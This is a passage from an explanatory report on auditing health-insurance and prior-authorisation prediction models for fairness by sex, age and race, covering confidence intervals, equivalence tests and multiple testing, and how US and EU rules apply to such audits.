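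They tried this on car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers, comparing zip codes where at least half of residents are not White with other zip codes of similar risk. An insurer had to meet two tolerances, 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and a ratio of 0.80, which allows one group to pay up to 25% more than the other. All 34 failed. USAA Casualty, for example, quoted about 9.5% more in the minority zip codes, with an interval of roughly 8% to 11%. That is well within the ratio limit but outside the dollar limit, so the insurer would have passed if Huang and Hooker had used only the ratio. (The quotes are for a single driver profile, so they illustrate the method better than they measure discrimination.)

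Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between certifying a violation and screening for one. Their certification test puts the burden of proof on the auditor, who assumes that the gap is within the tolerance and declares a violation only on strong evidence. This makes sense when a false accusation could lead to a fine. For early warnings, they offer tests that miss fewer real violations but raise more false alarms.

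### Anterior's audit of prior authorisation

In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited their own company's software, which recommends either approving a treatment request or escalating it to a human reviewer. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases and counted every disagreement as an error.

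A comparison passed if the 95% confidence interval for the gap in error rates was within ±5 percentage points. This is slightly stricter than an equivalence test at the 5% level, which requires only the 90% interval to fall within the limits. The comparisons by sex, age and type of insurance (a stand-in for income) passed easily. For sex, the interval ran from −1.74 to +0.65 points.

Race was harder to assess because the clinical documents mentioned it in only about 13% of cases, leaving 757 cases for White patients and 164 for non-White patients. The unadjusted comparison gave an interval of −4.82 to +3.68 points, just inside the limit. After the researchers adjusted for the medical guideline and one other characteristic at a time, the intervals extended past the limit, reaching +5.50 points in one version. They calculated that their significance test had only a 51% chance of detecting a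 true gap of 5 points and called the result inconclusive.

An error rate of 6.7% in 164 cases is only about 11 errors, so two or three cases could have changed the result of the simple comparison.

The limit of 5 percentage points is less convincing. Selvaraj and colleagues describe it as the smallest difference that matters in this kind of work, but the software's overall error rate was about 6%. The rule could therefore accept an error rate of 6% for one group and nearly 11% for another.

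Like NMAE, the error rate ignores the direction of errors. Wrongly approving a request and needlessly escalating one both count as errors, but only the second delays a patient's care. If the software needlessly escalated 5% of women's cases and wrongly approved 1%, with the figures reversed for men, both groups would have an error rate of 6%. Selvaraj and colleagues report the two kinds of error for the whole sample, 2.8% and 3.2%, but not for each group.

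### The margin of error of an NMAE

Audits of cost models can use intervals in the same way, though some publish none, including the audit of the Large Medical Model. Let R be a group's NMAE, normalised by the group's own mean cost ȳ. With n people in the group, and e and y for each person's error and actual cost, the approximate variance of R is:

Var(R) ≈ Var(|e| − R·y) / (n·ȳ²)

NMAE is a ratio of two averages that tend to rise and fall together, and the formula accounts for this. If a sample includes an extremely expensive patient, the mean absolute error and the mean cost both go up, so part of the effect cancels out. For each person, |e| − R·y is what remains after that cancellation.

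For a worked example, take a model with an NMAE of 0.78 and an R-squared of 0.25, close to the Large Medical Model's results. Assume that the standard deviation of costs is three times the mean, and that absolute error and actual cost have a correlation of 0.9. In units of the group's mean cost:

RMSE = 3 × √(1 − 0.25) = 2.60

standard deviation of |e| = √(2.60² − 0.78²) = 2.48

Var(|e| − R·y) = 2.48² + (0.78 × 3)² − 2 × 0.78 × 0.9 × 2.48 × 3 = 1.18

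The standard error of the NMAE is then √(1.18/n), or about 1.09/√n. For a predictive ratio near 1, the same calculation with the signed error in place of |e| − R·y gives a standard error of 2.60/√n.

| People in the group | 95% margin, NMAE | 95% margin, predictive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | ±0.013 | ±0.03 |
| 500 | ±0.095 | ±0.23 |

Suppose the NMAE is 0.78 for women and 0.79 for men. With 25,000 people in each group, the 90% interval for the gap is about −0.01 to +0.03, so the gap would pass an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.05 but not 0.02. With 500 in each group, the interval is about −0.10 to +0.12, and the same gap of 0.01 would be inconclusive under either tolerance.

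Estimating the predictive ratio with the same precision takes nearly six times as many people. A sample of 500 is too small to confirm that a group's ratio is within even CMS's wide range of 0.90 to 1.10. An 80% chance of confirming this would take about 5,800 people by the sample-size method in Lakens's primer, assuming the true ratio is exactly 1. Showing that women's and men's average signed errors differ by less than 5% of mean cost would take about 46,000 people of each sex.

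These figures depend on how skewed the costs are, but the assumptions look realistic. Irvin and colleagues had a margin of error of about $370 for a neighbourhood group of 13,656 people, which implies that the standard deviation of the errors was around two and a half times the mean cost. Hileman and Steele's random groups of 10,000 varied by about 7%, where this example would give 5%, so the true margins may be wider. For that reason, cost models are well suited to Riley's advice in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* to calculate the sample size for the particular model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb.

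The bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. From a group of 500, the auditor draws 500 people at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each person's predicted and actual costs stay together. The auditor calculates the NMAE for this sample and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The range containing the middle 90% of the results is the 90% interval. For a gap between women and men, the auditor resamples each group separately and records the difference in NMAE each time. If the data include several years for the same person, each draw should include all of that person's years, because those years aren't independent.

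Neither the formula nor the bootstrap can account for patients who never appeared in the data. If one person in a thousand has a catastrophic bill, a sample of 500 will include no such person about 61% of the time, and both methods will then give an interval that is too narrow.

### Many groups, few people in each

Checking women and men separately within each age band can reveal errors that a broader audit hides, but it leaves fewer people in each group. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, 75% of groups based on one attribute were large enough for an adequately powered test, compared with 31% of groups combining two attributes and none combining three. In the study's simulations, standard methods gave misleading error rates for groups of fewer than about 200 people.

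A fixed limit on the observed gap works badly here. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticizes such limits for treating a group of 10 people the same as a group of 10,000. The problem is worse when the auditor reports the largest gap between any two groups, as Adisa did. Under the assumptions of the worked example, if a model had the same true NMAE in 12 age-by-gender cells of 500 people each, the highest and lowest observed values would still differ by about 0.16 on average by chance.

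Running many significance tests also produces false alarms. If a model has no true gaps and an auditor tests 12 independent groups at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one group shows a significant gap. With 42 groups, the number of age-sex groups Zhong and colleagues used, the chance is 88%.

A common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/12, the second with 2 × 0.05/12, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its threshold, then flags that group and every group before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5% or less. Tang and colleagues show that the procedure works with their certification test in large samples when the groups don't overlap.

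Equivalence tests have a different problem with many groups. If a model must pass in every cell, adding cells doesn't make a false all-clear more likely, because a cell with a real violation still has only a 5% chance of passing. But it does make a fair model more likely to fail. A model with an 80% chance of passing in each of 12 independent cells has only a 7% chance of passing in all of them. An auditor can combine several years of data, or pull the estimates for small cells towards the overall average. Some cells will still have too few people for a verdict, and the audit should report them that way.

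### An audit tested on simulated patients

An auditor of a real model rarely knows the true disparities, so it is hard to tell how often audits are wrong. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an audit procedure and tested it on simulated patients, using disparities they had created themselves. The models predicted 16 medical outcomes, such as diabetes and sepsis. Roy and colleagues measured the gap between groups in two rates, the share of true cases the model caught and the share of people without the outcome it wrongly flagged, and used the larger gap.

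None of the models used any of the 15 audited attributes as inputs, so all of them would have passed a flip test. But the gap between the most and least affected groups still averaged 0.54 by neighbourhood deprivation and 0.51 by insurance, because other medical data differed between the groups.

The audit missed some sizeable gaps because the groups were too small. The gap by age averaged 0.113 but was not significant for any of the 16 outcomes. The smallest age group had only about 30 true cases, and Roy and colleagues estimate that the gap would have had to reach 0.33 to be detected reliably. They recommend reporting this minimum detectable gap next to every result, so that readers don't mistake a lack of data for a lack of disparity. But this minimum is only a rough guide, since the gap by disability was significant for all 16 outcomes at 0.095, below its estimated minimum of 0.17.

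The problem was worse for combinations of attributes. Race combined with insurance had the largest average gap, 0.70, but the smallest of those groups had about three true cases. The minimum detectable gap for that group was 1.02, above the maximum possible gap of 1. Roy and colleagues had not set a minimum group size in advance, so they did not test these combinations.

Another test in the audit was designed to identify the cause of a disparity by changing the medical data through which the model might be treating groups differently. When the researchers specified the right data to change, the test gave the correct answer in all 144 cases. They then had it change unrelated data in 48 cases where the model was the cause. The test found no material disparity in 36 of these cases and wrongly attributed the disparity to errors in the patients' recorded outcomes in the other 12. Its output did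 not indicate that the wrong data had been checked.

Roy and colleagues also monitored the models over time, with an alarm that went off when the gap stayed above its usual level for long enough. At the middle of three settings, the alarm caught 40 of 48 simulated deteriorations and gave 27 false alarms. A stricter setting cut the false alarms to 11 but caught only 38 of the deteriorations.

Roy and colleagues had generated three sets of patients, and the errors depended heavily on the set. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one set and seven of the eight missed deteriorations from another. An insurer that tunes an alarm on one population could therefore get far more false alarms, or miss far more real problems, in another. They advise choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then setting the alarm with data from the population where the model will run, and resetting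 it when that population changes.

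## What US and European rules require of insurers and developers

The law raises three separate questions: whether a model may use age or sex as an input, whether anyone must test its results by group, and how large a difference between groups is unlawful. As of December 2026, none of the main US and European rules limits NMAE, predictive ratios or any other measure of model error, and the only numerical limits they set are on premiums.

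| Rule | Who it binds | Covers | May a model use age or sex? | Testing by group | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 tool rule (US) | Hospitals, insurers and others with federal health funding | Age and sex | Yes, but this triggers extra duties | No set test | None given |
| SB21-169 (Colorado) | Insurers | Sex, not age | No outright ban | Not yet | None given |
| AI Act (EU) | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Discrimination that EU law bans | Yes | From December 2, 2027 | Developer chooses |
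| Premium rules (US) | Individual and small-group insurers | Age and sex | Only age may affect premiums | None | 3 to 1 for adult age |
| Unisex rule (EU) | Private insurers | Sex, not age | Yes, but not to charge women and men differently | None | No difference due to sex |

### Tools that guide patient care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to tools that support clinical decisions, which it calls "patient care decision support tools". The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of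 those tools. These requirements took effect on May 1, 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

The HHS rule on patient care decision tools binds the organisations that use them. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* lists hospitals, providers and health insurers among these. A developer that receives no federal health funding has no direct duty under the rule, although its customers may ask for evidence. According to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, the tools can include software for risk assessment, eligibility and utilization management. A cost model that picks patients for extra nursing care fits that description well. The same model probably falls outside the rule when an insurer uses it only to set premiums, because that isn't a clinical decision.

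The duties to identify and reduce risk depend on a tool's inputs. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used age and sex but not race, so it would come under these duties only because of its age and sex inputs. If the developer had left those out too, the general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but the specific duties would not. Yet removing an input doesn't remove the errors. Zhong and colleagues' embedding model didn't use age, and it still overpredicted older women's costs.

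HHS told organisations in a letter that the rule does not prescribe the steps they must take to identify risk. A hospital could question the vendor, look for published research or run its own subgroup audit. The rule also doesn't define an unlawful gap, and federal courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 covers unintended differences. A large predictive-ratio gap between women and men would be a good reason to investigate, but not automatically a violation.

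The tool rule is still in force, as is most of the 2024 regulation that contains it. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but the tool rule is not on the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026). HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections on age and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination.

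In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This is liability for a practice that harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. Title VI covers race, color and national origin, so the change doesn't directly affect audits by age or sex. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence for intentional discrimination, so an audit by race still has some legal use.

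### Colorado's law for insurers

Colorado's SB21-169, codified in the Colorado Revised Statutes as *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), bans unfair discrimination based on sex, race and several other characteristics, but not age. It applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, reimbursement methods and claims management.

The statute's definition of unfair discrimination is closer to a signed error than to an NMAE. It includes using outside data, or a model built on them, in a way that correlates with a protected characteristic and gives that group a disproportionately negative outcome. That outcome must also exceed the "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and costs. If a group costs 20% more, paying 20% more matches the difference in cost, but paying 40% more leaves an excess to explain. An NMAE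 can't reveal that excess because it ignores whether predictions are too high or too low. The statute doesn't specify how large an excess is unreasonable.

The law also requires the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for how insurers can show they have tested for unfair discrimination. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended an earlier rule for life insurers to health and car insurers, effective October 15, 2025. An insurer that uses outside consumer data must have a system for managing the risk, which includes board oversight, an inventory of models and monitoring for changes in performance. The insurer remains responsible for models it buys from vendors.

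That system only has to look for unfair discrimination by race. The statute covers sex, but the regulation doesn't require insurers to check for discrimination by sex.

A health insurer also comes under these requirements only if it uses outside consumer data, such as credit scores, locations or education, or models that draw on such data. The definition excludes an individual's medical records, so a model that uses only diagnoses and treatments from a patient's history is probably exempt, though the regulation doesn't mention claims data. Adding neighbourhood data, such as the census figures that reduced underprediction for some of Irvin and colleagues' neighbourhood groups, could bring the model under the requirements and create extra paperwork.

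Colorado's regulation asks insurers to describe the quantitative testing they carry out under the state's requirements, but the state still hasn't written those requirements. In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing any testing in their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected descriptions in later ones. The June 2026 version removed that end date and extended the exemption to health and car insurers, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* (2026). The exemption now lasts until the state adopts testing rules for each type of insurance. The Division's 2023 draft testing rules for life insurers would have used a statistical method to estimate race and ethnicity from names and addresses, but they would not have required an audit by age or sex.

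### The EU AI Act and its new start date

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk AI used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. This includes a cost model that helps set a person's health premium. It is less clear whether an ordinary linear regression is covered, because the Act's definition of AI is ambiguous about simple statistical methods.

Most of the duties for these systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) lists insurance among the affected uses.

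Once its duties take effect, the Act will require more of developers than either US rule does. Article 10 requires them to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take suitable steps against any they find. Article 13 requires the instructions for users to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. Developers must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that are set in advance and suit its purpose (Article 9). Article 27 requires insurers to assess the system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

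The Act therefore requires a tolerance but does not specify one. Nothing in the text specifically prevents a developer from choosing an NMAE gap of 0.05 between women and men. But NMAE seems a poor fit for pricing, because it does not distinguish overprediction from underprediction. The official standards may eventually give more guidance. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay to the need to have standards and support measures in place.

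The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect bias, as Orrick notes. EU data protection law treats data on race and health as sensitive, but not data on age or sex, so the change should help most with audits by race or health status, which insurers have found harder to carry out.

### Limits on age and sex in premiums

In the US individual and small-group markets, including the marketplaces, the Affordable Care Act lets premiums vary only by age, tobacco use, location and whether the plan covers an individual or a family. Under 45 CFR 147.102, an insurer can charge the oldest adults at most three times what it charges a 21-year-old for the same plan. If the younger person pays $300 a month, the insurer can charge the older one no more than $900, even if a model correctly predicts costs five times as high. Insurers can't vary these premiums by sex.

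These limits apply to the premium, not the model. An insurer can still include sex when it forecasts its total costs for next year, but it can't use that forecast to charge women and men different prices.

The EU rule for private insurance is similar but covers only sex. Under a 2004 directive, using sex to calculate premiums and benefits must not lead to differences between individuals. Member states could make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In the Test-Achats case, named after a Belgian consumer organisation, the Court of Justice of the European Union declared that exception invalid from December 21, 2012.

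An insurer therefore can't charge women more because they are women, even if women cost more than men and its model predicts both groups' costs perfectly. A subgroup audit uses almost the opposite standard, since its ideal result is a predictive ratio of 1 for each sex.

The ruling still lets insurers use sex for internal purposes such as setting reserves, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2011). The guidelines also allow prices based on factors that correlate with sex, if these are real risk factors in their own right. For instance, a larger engine can raise a car insurance premium even if men drive more of the cars with larger engines. A diagnosis could also raise a health insurance premium, unless national law prevents it. The directive doesn't limit pricing by age, but national law can, as it does for basic health insurance in the Netherlands.

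### One insurer and three uses of its model

Suppose that an insurer has a model that predicts the right total but underpredicts women's costs:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Mean actual cost | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Mean predicted cost | $6,300 | $5,700 |
| NMAE, group's own average | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Predictive ratio | 0.90 | 1.14 |

**Plan payment.** If a government paid health plans with this model, the insurer would lose $35 million on women and gain $35 million on men. A rival with 60,000 women and 40,000 men would lose $14 million overall. None of the rules in the first table requires a payment formula to be accurate for each sex. The closest thing to a standard is the range of 0.90 to 1.10 that CMS treats as acceptable accuracy for its Medicare formula, though the range doesn't define discrimination. The women's ratio would be just inside that range and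 the men's outside it.

The answer could change if the insurer used the model to pay clinics a fixed amount per patient. Colorado's law covers reimbursement methods, and a clinic with mostly female patients would receive too little. Someone would still have to show that the underpayment led to a worse outcome for the women themselves, for example because the clinic cut back their care.

Insurers in the US individual and small-group markets can't charge women more than men, whatever the model's error. But the error can make everyone's premium too low if more women enrol than expected. If 60% of members are women, the average prediction is $6,060 and the average cost is $6,200, a shortfall of $140 per member.

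Large employers' plans fall outside those federal premium rules. If the insurer priced them with this model, an employer with a workforce of 80% men would pay $420 too much per worker, and one with 80% women would pay $420 too little. The underprediction would benefit employers with mostly female workforces, so an auditor who assumed that low predictions always hurt the group concerned would misidentify who was harmed.

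In the EU, whether an insurer can charge women and men different premiums depends on why the model's predictions differ. An insurer couldn't charge women $600 more than men if that difference came from the model's use of sex, even though the true difference in cost is $2,000. If the $600 came entirely from diagnoses or other real risk factors, the European Commission's guidelines would generally allow it. From December 2027, the developer would also need to test the model against suitable metrics.

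When an insurer uses predicted cost to select people for care, underprediction could keep women out of a programme. Suppose the insurer offers a nurse to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $30,000, and every woman's prediction is 10% too low and every man's 14% too high. A woman would need an expected cost of about $33,300 to qualify, while a man would need only about $26,300.

The Section 1557 tool rule is the most relevant in this case. If the insurer receives federal health funding and the model uses sex, the insurer must identify the tool and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. Equal NMAEs would be weak evidence of such efforts, because the insurer could use the same data to find within minutes that the model scores women too low. If the model doesn't use sex or any other listed characteristic, only the general ban applies, even though the women lose the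 same places.

Correcting the cost predictions might not make the selection fair. In the hospital data that Modenesi and colleagues analysed, women tended to have fewer chronic conditions than men with the same predicted cost. The insurer would therefore need to compare how ill women and men near the threshold are before deciding how much to raise the women's scores.
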